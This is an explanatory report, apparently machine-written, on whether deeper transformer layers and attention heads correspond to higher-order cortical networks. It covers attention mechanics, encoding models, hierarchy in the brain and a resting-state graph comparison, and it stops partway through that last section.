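# Transformer layers and the cortical hierarchy: do deeper layers match higher-order brain networks?

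## Transformers, the cortex and how the two are compared

A transformer is the type of artificial neural network behind today's large language models and many image and speech systems. It processes its input through a stack of layers. Several studies report that these layers resemble regions of the human cerebral cortex in a matching order, a correspondence this report calls an order match. They report that the shallow layers, nearest the input, resemble brain networks close to the senses and to movement, and that the deep layers, nearest the output, resemble higher-order networks, which combine information across the senses and over time. For instance, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe such a trend among individual components of transformers in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*.

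The idea that deeper layers match higher-order brain areas came from image recognition. In the mid-2010s, neuroscientists compared the visual cortex with convolutional networks, which pass a picture through successive banks of filters. They reported that successive layers corresponded to successive visual areas. Whether the idea carries over to transformers depends partly on what their layers contain, which is rather different from the contents of convolutional layers.

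### Inside a transformer

A language model given the sentence "They hatch the secret plan" first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. At first, the embedding for "plan" is the same whether the word means a plot or an architect's drawing. In BERT-base, a 2018 language model that many of the brain studies use, an embedding has 768 numbers. The model also needs some record of word order, because the attention calculation would otherwise treat the sentence as an unordered collection. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) added to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

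An attention head moves information between positions. It has three learned matrices, and multiplying a token's embedding by them gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "plan", the head takes the dot product of the query for "plan" with the key of every token in the sentence, its own included. The larger the product, the more weight that token gets. The softmax function turns the products into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output for "plan" is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

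$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the products in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors produce more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores push the softmax into a region where training has almost no gradient to work with.

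Suppose that, after this scaling, the scores for "plan" are 2 for "hatch", 1 for "secret" and 0 for the other three tokens. The weights are then about 0.56 for "hatch", 0.21 for "secret" and 0.08 for each of the rest, so the output is mostly the value vector of "hatch". *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar phrase to explain a head in BERT that links verbs with their direct objects. The head's output changes the embedding of "plan" to reflect that someone is hatching the plan rather than revising or abandoning it.

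The output vector of a single head is called its headwise transformation. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, so one can link a verb to its object while another links an adjective to its noun. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all, and each headwise transformation has 64 numbers. In BERT, a token can draw on the tokens before and after it. GPT-2, another language model common in this research, masks the later tokens, so "secret" can never draw on "plan". Kumar and colleagues chose BERT as their main model because listeners also use later words to revise their understanding of earlier ones.

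A feed-forward network follows the attention heads. It processes each position separately, so the embedding of "plan" gets context from other words only through the heads. In the 2017 model, the network expands each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512.

Neither the heads nor the feed-forward network replaces the embedding. Both add to it. Leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vectors, the embedding after layer $\ell$ is

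$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the initial embedding, $a^{(k)}$ the combined contribution of the heads in layer $k$, and $m^{(k)}$ that of the feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Textbook descriptions have a layer join the outputs of its heads end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head making its own separate addition to the stream. Once there, information persists unless a later layer removes it.

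This makes it harder to establish whether layers and brain regions follow the same order. A deep embedding may keep most of the information in the shallow ones and add much more. Convolutional networks usually shrink their representation from layer to layer, which, as Kumar and colleagues point out, pushes them to discard low-level detail, but BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers at every layer. A deep BERT layer could therefore predict activity in a sensory region and a higher-order region about equally well, so its success in the higher-order region would be weak evidence of a shared order. Headwise transformations are the updates that individual heads compute at each layer. They do not accumulate across layers as embeddings do, so they give researchers something more specific to compare with brain activity.

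Image transformers use the same machinery with patches of a picture in place of words. Speech transformers apply it to short stretches of sound.

### The cortex from sensory to higher-order networks

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Some parts of it deal mainly with one sense or with movement. The visual cortex is at the back of the head, and the auditory cortex is in the temporal lobe. The areas for touch and movement are strips on either side of the central sulcus, a deep groove running down from the top of the brain. Most of the rest is association cortex, where information from several sources is combined.

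Researchers often divide the cortex into networks using functional connectivity. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), which borrows the concept to study attention heads, defines it as the statistical dependence between the activity of different regions, typically a correlation over time. The paper contrasts it with structural connectivity, the physical wiring. Two regions can have strongly correlated activity without a direct fibre between them. Functional connectivity is usually measured while people rest in a scanner with no task to perform.

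In *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011) used data from 1,000 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 to group points on the cortical surface that had similar patterns of connectivity. They did this once with seven clusters and once with 17. The seven-cluster version has become a standard atlas of intrinsic connectivity networks, which are sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together at rest. When Yeo and colleagues ran the seven-cluster analysis separately on two groups of 500 people, 97.4% of the points fell into the same network both times.

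Two of the seven networks, the visual and somatomotor, count as sensory for an order match. Sensory and motor cortex covers only about 35% of the cortical surface. The other five are the dorsal attention, ventral attention, frontoparietal, default mode and limbic networks. Yeo and colleagues took the names from earlier literature as convenient labels and warn against reading too much into them. Their ventral attention network, for example, probably merges several networks that other researchers keep separate, including the salience network. "Attention" here refers to a person's attention, so the presence of attention heads in transformers is no evidence of a match.

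Two weaknesses in the atlas affect comparisons with models. It places auditory cortex inside the somatomotor network, and Yeo and colleagues could not tell whether the two belong together or whether the signal had blurred across the narrow fissure between them. A study of speech that uses only the seven networks would therefore mix hearing with touch and movement. The limbic network's borders are also uncertain, because it lies around the temporal pole and the underside of the frontal lobe, where the scanner loses signal.

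The seven labels have no order of their own, so most of the literature takes one from the principal gradient. In *Situating the default-mode network along a principal gradient of macroscale cortical organization*, Margulies, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) derived this gradient from resting scans of 820 adults. They started with a matrix of functional connectivity between 91,282 points in the brain and applied diffusion embedding, a technique that places points with similar connectivity near each other on a small number of axes. The principal gradient is the axis that accounts for the most variation. The primary visual, auditory and somatomotor regions lie at one end. At the other is the default mode network, a set of regions active when people remember, imagine the future or think about other people's minds.

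| Network | Functions commonly associated with it | Place on the principal gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Seeing | Sensory end |
| Somatomotor | Touch, movement and, in this atlas, hearing | Sensory end |
| Dorsal attention | Deliberate direction of attention | Between the ends |
| Ventral attention | Detection of salient events | Between the ends |
| Frontoparietal | Cognitive control, working memory | Between the ends |
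| Default mode | Memory, social thought, mind-wandering | Far end from the senses |
| Limbic | Emotion, motivation | Spread over a wide range |

Margulies and colleagues found several kinds of evidence for interpreting this axis as running from perception to abstraction. In a database of earlier brain-imaging studies, one end was associated with terms such as "motor" and "visual perception" and the other with "social cognition" and "autobiographical memory". Tracing studies of nerve fibres in macaques gave a similar axis. Regions close to the peaks of the default mode network also lie far from the primary sensory areas along the cortical surface, and a linear fit between position on the gradient and physical distance explains 55% of the variation.

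The sensory end of the gradient, however, includes several distinct regions. The axis with the second-most variation separates visual cortex from somatomotor and auditory cortex, so a language model and an image model that both "match the sensory end" could match quite different tissue. The gradient also does not show which way signals travel, because resting correlations, as Yeo and colleagues note, cannot distinguish signals going up from the senses from signals coming back down.

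### Recording brain activity

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow and oxygenation. These changes follow neural activity through mechanisms that researchers only partly understand. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres wide that each hold a very large number of neurons. Many studies average the signal across the voxels in a parcel, a small patch of brain defined by an atlas.

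Functional MRI locates brain activity well but times it poorly. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, a survey by Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), gives one to four seconds for a scan of the whole brain. The blood response takes several seconds to build up and fade. In the stories Kumar and colleagues used, people heard an average of 3.75 words during each 1.5-second scan, so any processing steps the brain completes within a single word end up in the same measurement.

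Electrocorticography (ECoG) can separate such steps because surgeons place electrodes directly on the surface of the brain, where they record the electrical activity of nearby neurons millisecond by millisecond. Researchers can then test whether deeper layers match later responses, which fMRI is too slow to show. The participants are patients, mostly with severe epilepsy, and their doctors choose where the electrodes go based on medical need, so no single patient provides a map from sensory cortex to the default mode network. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) are also fast, but they record from outside the skull and locate the source of a signal much less precisely.

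### Encoding models

Researchers most often compare transformers with the brain using an encoding model, a regression that predicts activity in a part of the brain from a transformer's internal vectors for the same stimulus. According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), if the prediction succeeds, we can conclude that some information in those vectors is also present in that part of the brain. Successful prediction does not show how either system computed that information.

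In Kumar and colleagues' study, for example, volunteers listened to spoken stories of about 13 minutes in a scanner. For each scan, the researchers gave BERT the words spoken during that scan, with the words from the preceding 20 scans as context, then averaged the vectors for the current words. Each layer's embeddings form a table $X$ with one row per scan and 768 columns. Because the blood response is slow, the researchers included the columns four times, shifted by 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 seconds, and used the regression to find the best mixture of delays for each of 1,000 parcels.

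Ridge regression then finds a weight for every column. If $y$ is the activity of one voxel or parcel over all the scans, the weights are

$$\hat{w}=\arg\min_{w}\ \lVert y-Xw\rVert^{2}+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^{2}=\left(X^{\top}X+\lambda I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. The penalty is needed because the data are scarce. Four copies of 768 columns require 3,072 weights per parcel, but one of the stories lasted only 534 scans, and the researchers held back a third of those for testing. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the training scans perfectly, and most of them would predict new scans poorly.

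Researchers choose $\lambda$ by trying different values within the training data. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, chose it separately for every voxel, layer and person. Kumar and colleagues used banded ridge regression, a variant that gives different groups of columns their own penalties. One group held the BERT vectors, and others held simple properties of the speech, such as the number of words per scan. Kumar and colleagues dropped these other groups before computing predictions, so that less of the activity that merely follows the speaker's pace would be attributed to BERT.

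The test uses scans that played no part in the fitting. These need to form a continuous stretch of the story, since neighbouring scans look alike and a random selection would leave near-copies of the test data in the training set. The usual brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity,

$$r=\text{corr}\left(y_{\text{test}},\,X_{\text{test}}\hat{w}\right)$$

where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none at all. Some studies report the share of variance explained, $R^2$, instead, as *Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* (2023) does, and the two kinds of score are not interchangeable.

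Fitting a separate encoding model for each transformer layer gives every brain region one brain score per layer. The layer with the highest score is the region's preferred layer. The basic test is whether preferred layers get deeper from sensory to higher-order regions, as they should if the two orders match. However, brain scores have weaknesses that can produce a false trend or hide a real one.

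Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because part of any recording is noise. The noise ceiling estimates the best score that any model could reach. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the response to the stimulus and $N$ the variance of the noise. The largest share of variance a model can explain is then

$$NC=\frac{S^{2}}{S^{2}+N}$$

a formula that *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) applies to brain responses to images. The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of this. If the noise has three times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is 0.25 of the variance, or a correlation of 0.5. A brain score of 0.3, which looks poor, would then be 60% of the maximum.

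Researchers can separate signal from noise by presenting the same stimulus several times. The Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* calls the fraction of variance that stays consistent across repetitions the explainable variance. Repetition works less well for stories than for photographs, because a person who hears a story again already knows how it ends. Kumar and colleagues therefore estimated the noise ceiling from agreement between people, correlating each listener's activity with the average over all listeners. That average included the listener's own data, which raises the ceiling somewhat and makes the resulting percentages conservative. This kind of ceiling captures only the responses that people share, so "half of the noise ceiling" may not mean the same thing in a study of stories as in a study of repeated images.

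### Representational similarity analysis

The other standard method, representational similarity analysis, compares which stimuli evoke similar responses in each system, without fitting any weights. If a person looks at photographs of a wolf, a dog and a teapot, the wolf and the dog should evoke similar patterns across the voxels of a region that represents kinds of objects, and the teapot should evoke a different one. The grouping may be quite different in a region that represents outlines and brightness.

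For $n$ stimuli, researchers compute the dissimilarity of each pair of patterns, often as

$$D_{ij}=1-\text{corr}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the pattern of activity that stimulus $i$ evokes. The resulting table of $n$ rows and $n$ columns is the representational dissimilarity matrix. Its diagonal is zero and its two halves mirror each other, so 100 photographs give 4,950 distinct values. The same calculation on a layer's embeddings gives a second matrix of exactly the same size, even if the brain region has 300 voxels and the embedding 768 numbers. The score is the correlation between the two sets of values, commonly a rank correlation, which considers only their order from most to least alike.

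Representational similarity analysis and encoding models can disagree about the same layer. In the basic form of representational similarity analysis, every voxel and every number in the embedding contributes to the dissimilarities. The regression in an encoding model can give most of its weight to the few numbers that help predict a region and very little to the rest. A deep layer that still carries sensory detail in a small part of its embedding may therefore predict visual cortex well, even though its dissimilarity matrix is very different from that of visual cortex.

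## Whether layers and cortical regions each form an ordered hierarchy

Transformer layers can be matched to cortical regions in order only if the layers and the regions each have an order. Researchers commonly call both a hierarchy, but the word has several meanings. In *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, Hilgetag and Goulas (2020) counted more than 2,500 papers on hierarchy in brain networks and found at least four uses of the term, sometimes mixed within a single paper.

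### Four meanings of hierarchy

Four meanings matter for an order match. They overlap with Hilgetag and Goulas's list but are not identical to it.

- Sequence of processing: a region's place depends on how many steps separate it from the input.
- Growing abstraction: later regions represent more general properties. In the visual cortex, the first area, V1, represents the wavelength of light, while V4 represents categories of colour, an example from *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*.
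- Growing span of context: later regions respond to more of what came before.
- Anatomical rank: a region's place follows from the pattern of its wiring, whatever the region does.

Ranking cortical regions by response time could put an area in a very different place than ranking them by how much preceding context affects their response. One example is the frontal eye field, which helps to direct the gaze. In macaques, it responds to a visual stimulus at nearly the same time as a group of visual areas that are different numbers of connections away from the retina. In humans, it seems to rank near the top of the cortex by span of context. In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), Hasson and colleagues found that its response to a film depended on roughly the last 36 seconds, three times as long as for some other higher regions. This comparison crosses species and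 methods, so it is only an illustration.

### Specialisation by depth in transformers

In a transformer, a layer's anatomical rank is by design also its place in the processing sequence, since layer 7 cannot run until layer 6 has finished. But the architecture does not require abstraction or span of context to grow with depth. Even in the first layer, an attention head can draw on any position the model allows. Researchers therefore have to examine trained models to find out whether abstraction or span of context grows with depth.

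The early evidence came from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a layer's embeddings to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech. Tenney and colleagues applied probes to BERT in 2019, and later papers still cite them for a rough division of labour between layers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes the early layers as handling word identity, position and syntax, the middle layers as handling meaning in context, and the late layers as preparing the output. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not necessarily that the model uses it there.

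In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) studied the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families and proposed that models that predict the next token process text in four stages. The earliest layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. For example, one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece. The following layers build features of meaning but make little progress towards a prediction. From about the midpoint, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, and in the final layers neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them. Lad and colleagues present these stages as a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy.

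Their measurements also give some support to the idea that the span of context grows in deeper layers, since the previous five tokens receive more attention in the early layers than in later ones.

If the last layers turn meaning into one particular next token, the most abstract embeddings probably lie somewhere before the end. Based on abstraction alone, we should expect the default mode network to match those layers rather than the deepest ones.

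Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tracked next-token predictions across the layers of four language models. They used a tuned lens, a learned map that converts the embedding at any layer into a next-token prediction. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% at the final layer. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of context, which makes common words the best guess. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the final layer.

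The prediction settled earlier for function words such as "the" than for nouns and verbs. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the rest. A given layer may therefore be at a late stage for one word and an early stage for the next. Brain studies that average a layer's vectors over several words, as Kumar and colleagues did within each scan, would blur this variation.

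Gupta and colleagues also found two phases when models answered multiple-choice questions. The valid options became the top-ranked predictions in roughly the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them in later layers. They checked this without the lens by taking a vector from a question about sentiment and inserting it at the same layer while Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question. After an early insertion, the model could still answer A, B, C or D, but after a later one it answered "positive" or "negative". This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the intervention changed the model's answers.

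Image models show a clearer progression. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four vision transformers with the same 12-layer architecture but different training. They treated each of the 768 outputs of a layer's feed-forward network as a neuron. For each neuron, they found which of about 113,000 pictures activated it most, then used a model trained on images and captions to pick the best label from 20,000 common English words.

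Colours were the main category in the first layer, where 19 neurons of one model were labelled "green", but colour labels had almost disappeared by the last layer. Textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels started below 100 and roughly doubled. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed a similar trend, but its architecture encourages this because its early filters cover only a small patch of the picture. A vision transformer can combine information from the whole picture in layer 1, so its progression must owe much more to training.

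Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose labels fitted better than average, a little over 300 of the 768 in each layer. One of the four models, DINOv2, was a partial exception. The pictures that activated its neurons were most complex in the middle layers, slightly simpler after that, and more complex again at the end.

Attention heads follow a looser order. *Attention heads of large language models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews heads with known functions and sorts them into four stages: recalling knowledge, identifying information in the context, reasoning, and preparing the answer. These stages mostly run from shallow to deep layers.

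Part of this order is necessary. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, the head raises the probability of "Smith". It can do this only if an earlier head has recorded, at the position of "Smith", that the previous word was "Mary". However, Zheng and colleagues took their four stages from accounts of human problem-solving, so being able to sort heads into those stages is not independent evidence that models resemble people. Their paper also describes cases, including multiple-choice questions, where a model returns to an earlier stage in its deeper layers.

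### Limits of the order in transformers

The strongest evidence against a strict sequence comes from rearranging the layers. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models typically kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. In the middle layers, a swap did less harm than a deletion, which suggests that the exact order of some operations matters little. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia, though not in GPT-2.

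Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections, which add each layer's output to the embedding, are partly responsible. Because information can bypass any layer, training may produce many short computational paths instead of one long chain. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) discusses a related idea called iterative inference, in which each layer receives a rough version of the final answer and reduces the remaining error. Several attention heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one to receive the right signal does it.

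The deeper layers are still needed for some tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that removed layers and tested models on a wider range of tasks. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for the probabilities models assigned to text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and generating text. Lad and colleagues measured next-token predictions on ordinary text, which may understate how much removing a deep layer harms a model.

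If swapping layers 14 and 15 barely reduces a model's performance, then finding that one brain region best matches layer 14 and its neighbour best matches layer 15 is only weak evidence that layers and brain regions follow the same order. A difference between the early and late thirds of the model is more informative.

Attention heads within a layer are also far from uniform. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, trained probes on every head in six vision-language models to look for eight functions, such as recognising objects, arithmetic and inference. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of the heads identified any of these functions with more than 90% accuracy. Heads for inference were more common in the higher layers, but heads for mathematics were scattered throughout.

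When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of mathematics heads in the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its accuracy on mathematical questions fell to zero, compared with about 66% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. A layer's average may therefore describe its most specialised heads poorly.

*Transformer Connectomics* studies this organisation across a whole model by treating heads as nodes in a graph. The structural link between two heads measures how strongly the earlier one writes into the directions of the residual stream that the later one reads. The functional link is the correlation between their activity over a large sample of text. Heads in the same layer read the same stream, which greatly inflates the functional links between them. The main analysis therefore first removes the effect of the stream's overall size.

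Even after this correction, the heads in a layer form distinct groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, where sets of four heads share key and value matrices, the strength of functional links averaged 0.36 within a set and 0.18 between sets in the same layer. In GPT-2 Small, functional links alone recovered part of a known circuit of 26 heads that identifies which person a sentence refers to. The recovered groups matched the heads' known roles with a score of 0.37–0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for a model with random weights.

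*Transformer Connectomics* also measures how closely functional links follow structural ones at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two falls from 0.17 in the first third of the layers to 0.01 in the last. In Pythia-160M, it falls from 0.40 to −0.07. GPT-2 Small has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-160M, yet its correlation is strongest in the middle and last thirds, at 0.20 in each. The relation between structure and function also changes systematically along the cortex, but these three models share no common profile to compare with it. The profile seems to depend on training and on details such as how a model encodes position. The paper does not claim that heads correspond to brain regions.

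Residual connections also let early information reach late layers. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled what each feed-forward network adds to the embedding, so the near-absence of colour neurons in the last layer does not mean the embedding has lost colour information. They cite work that found residual connections kept simple concepts available throughout convolutional networks.

### Evidence for order in the cortex

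The classic evidence for a cortical hierarchy is anatomical and comes from the visual cortex of macaques. The cortex consists of several thin sheets of cells, which are also called layers but are unrelated to transformer layers. Connections that start mostly in the upper sheets and end in a middle one count as forward, while those that start mostly in the deep sheets and end outside that middle one count as backward. In 1991, Felleman and Van Essen used these patterns to arrange the visual areas in a hierarchy, with forward connections running up it and backward connections running down.

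Hilgetag and Goulas report that the best arrangements of more than 300 connections break the rules only six times. But hundreds of thousands of arrangements do equally well, and only V1 and V2 occupy the same levels in all of them. Anatomy therefore doesn't give a unique ranking of the areas above V1 and V2.

Anatomical level also predicts response times poorly, since areas on different levels often respond almost simultaneously. The number of connections separating each area from the retina predicts them much better and produces a flatter arrangement. Hilgetag and Goulas also compared the visual network with artificial networks of the same size. It was more sequential than a random network but less so than a strict chain, so they call it "semi-sequential".

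They trace anatomical rank to gradual changes in the tissue. Neuron density, the size of certain cells and the number of contact points on them all change together along a cortical axis between the limbic areas and the primary sensory areas. They prefer to call this an axis rather than a hierarchy because the change is gradual, not stepwise.

The span of context that each region integrates gives better evidence of order across the whole cortex. To measure it, researchers cut a film or story into pieces, shuffle them and check whether a region still responds similarly across people. Shuffling ten-second pieces should barely affect a region that integrates only the last second, but it should make responses much less reliable in a region that needs a minute of context. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* draws on one such experiment, which used three versions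 of the film *Dog Day Afternoon*: intact, in pieces of about 7 to 22 seconds, and in pieces of about 0.5 to 1.6 seconds. Voxels that responded reliably to all three versions counted as integrating context over a short window.

In Hasson and colleagues' study of silent films, early visual areas responded reliably whether the film ran forwards, backwards or in scrambled order. The superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, depended on about 12 seconds of context, and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes depended on about 36 seconds. Similarly, *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* reports that early auditory cortex responds reliably to a story however finely it is shuffled, while higher areas do so only if the paragraphs stay intact. *Augmenting Human Selves Through Artificial Agents* reports that paragraphs in these studies lasted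 about 38 seconds on average and associates this timescale with the default mode network.

These windows do not grow evenly, however. *Predicting neuronal dynamics with a delayed gain control model* reports an increase of only about 30% between V1 and the areas just beyond V3, whereas the part of the visual field that a neuron responds to more than doubles between V1 and V3. The windows may not be fixed either. *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation* measured how long patterns of activity stay stable across the cortex and found that the duration varied within each region, perhaps with events in the film.

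Connectivity supports the same ordering as context, since the principal gradient also ends at the default mode network. The gradient does not show which way signals travel. *In vivo cartography of state-dependent signal flow hierarchy* tries to address this by estimating the direction of influence between regions of the human cortex. It finds that most negative influences run from association regions to sensory ones, and it uses its estimates to rank regions. This approach is promising, but it relies on statistical estimates, whereas such rankings in macaques use tissue data.

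### Objections to a single cortical hierarchy

Researchers have no generally accepted way to measure how hierarchical a brain network is. *A hierarchy index for networks in the brain* (2023) notes that almost all earlier reports used other information, such as what each region does, to help identify the levels. This risks circularity, because a ranking based partly on function can be expected to match function.

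The near-simultaneous responses in visual cortex suggest that signals take parallel routes, and some accounts of scene perception also propose two routes. Signals also travel backwards. In theories of predictive coding, which *From hidden springs to endless oceans* contrasts with the traditional one-way view, higher regions shape perception by sending expectations down to lower ones. A shallow transformer layer receives nothing from a deep one during a single pass through the model. fMRI is too slow to separate a first response from later feedback, so a sensory region could appear to match a deep layer because of feedback from higher regions.

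Some routes bypass most of the cortex. Lee, Baracco and colleagues (2026), in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*, point out that every cortical area, whatever its rank, has direct connections with structures below the cortex. Under the "shallow brain hypothesis", fast decisions and movements may rely mainly on these short routes. They built a model with one long cortical pathway and one short subcortical pathway, then tested it on a task from monkey experiments in which a cue determined whether the model had to look towards the brighter of two squares or away from it.

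The short pathway drove the quick looks towards the bright square, and the cortical pathway took over when the model had to look away. The model's average reaction times were 189 and 241 milliseconds, close to the monkeys' 179 and 231. This shows that two such pathways could produce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they do so in the brain, because Lee and colleagues built both the short pathway and the signal that suppresses it into the model.

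The most important objection for language models concerns the language network, a group of frontal and temporal regions in the left hemisphere. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes it as strongly interconnected and selective for language. If context grew steadily within this network, some regions should process words and others whole sentences. Blank and Fedorenko (2020), in *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, tested this with scrambled stories. They located the language regions in each volunteer, because the exact positions vary between people, and found no evidence that the regions' windows differ. In MIT News' *Scientists find neurons process language on different timescales*, Fedorenko says that in dozens of fMRI experiments these areas "all seem to do the same thing".

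Differences do exist on a finer scale. In *Neural populations in the language network* (2024), Regev, Casto and colleagues recorded from electrodes in 22 patients and found groups of neurons with windows of about one, four and six words. These groups are interleaved across the network, so they are hard to distinguish with fMRI. A language region may resemble a transformer layer in this way, since a layer's heads also have mixed roles.

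There is still a coarser order when regions outside the language network are included. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* attributes connecting sentences into a coherent text to other regions, which resemble the default mode network. This leaves three broad levels for someone listening to a story: auditory cortex, the language network, and regions like the default mode network. If a study finds a fine gradient of preferred layers within the language network, something other than a growing integration window must explain that gradient.

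### Which kinds of order each side supports

| Meaning | Transformers | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of processing | Fixed by construction, though many middle layers tolerate swaps | Partial, with parallel routes and feedback |
| Growing abstraction | Well supported, but the last layers of language models turn towards the next token | Supported as a broad trend from sensory regions to the default mode network |
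| Growing span of context | Some support, from more local attention in early layers | Well supported across the cortex, but not between language regions |
| Anatomical rank | The same as sequence | Regular in macaque visual cortex, but with no unique ranking |

The best candidate for a shared order is therefore a broad increase in abstraction. Span of context is also plausible, but the evidence for transformers and the cortex covers very different ranges. The stories in Kumar and colleagues' study ran at about 2.5 words per second. At that rate, the five tokens that Lad and colleagues counted as local would last two seconds at most, while a 38-second paragraph would contain about 95 words. Attention is more local in early layers, which is consistent with a step from words to phrases but cannot show whether deep layers integrate whole paragraphs as the default mode network appears to do.

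## Matching attention heads to resting-state brain networks

Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that attention heads match brain networks in order of depth, based on a comparison that uses no text, pictures or sound. In *A Unified Geometric Space Bridging AI Models and the Human Brain*, they turned 62,480 heads from 151 transformers into graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by weighted links, and compared each one with graphs of the seven intrinsic connectivity networks. In the vision transformers they examined layer by layer, shallow heads mostly resembled the limbic and visual networks, while deeper heads resembled the two attention networks and, less often, the default mode network. They posted this version on 28 October 2025 and later revised it under the title *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*.

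Comparing graphs requires no shared stimulus, so one study can include image, language and multimodal models. An encoding model requires the person and the transformer to receive the same input, so a study of spoken stories cannot include an image model. But the graph comparison covers only the general pattern of connections, which two systems can share while computing different things.

### Seven brain networks as graphs

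The brain data are resting fMRI scans of 1,042 adults aged 18 to 35, from the Human Connectome Project and its Chinese counterpart. Chen and colleagues started with an anatomical atlas of 68 regions and split each region into ridges and grooves, which gave 136 regions. For each person, they averaged the signal within each region and correlated the signals for all 9,180 pairs of regions. They then averaged these correlations across participants.

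Next, they assigned each region to whichever of Yeo and colleagues' seven networks it overlapped most, as measured by the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas). The atlas follows the folds of the cortex, not its connectivity, so a region can straddle two networks, but the whole region is still assigned to one.

The researchers then treated each network as a graph, with regions as nodes and correlations as links. They removed negative correlations and applied a softmax to each row of the correlation matrix, so the links leaving a region sum to one, like a token's attention weights.

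Chen and colleagues later reduced each graph to five numbers, so the brain side of the comparison consists of 35 numbers. The large sample makes these averages stable. However, a single group graph per network does not show how much the networks vary between people, so it provides no basis for judging whether a head's similarity to one network differs meaningfully from its similarity to another.

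### A head's graph without an input

In a head's graph, the nodes are positions in the input. A vision transformer typically cuts a picture into 14 rows of 14 patches and adds a class token, which collects information for the final classification. This gives 197 nodes. The links are the attention weights the head would produce if the embeddings contained only position:

$$A^{(\ell,h)}=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{PW_Q^{(\ell,h)}\left(PW_K^{(\ell,h)}\right)^{\top}+R^{(\ell,h)}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

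Here $P$ holds one position vector per token, $W_Q^{(\ell,h)}$ and $W_K^{(\ell,h)}$ are the query and key matrices of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $d_h$ is the dimension of a key vector. Some models add a bonus or penalty $R^{(\ell,h)}$ based on the relative position of two tokens; in the others it is zero. The formula resembles the ordinary attention formula but uses $P$ instead of the full embeddings, so the graph is the same whatever the image shows.

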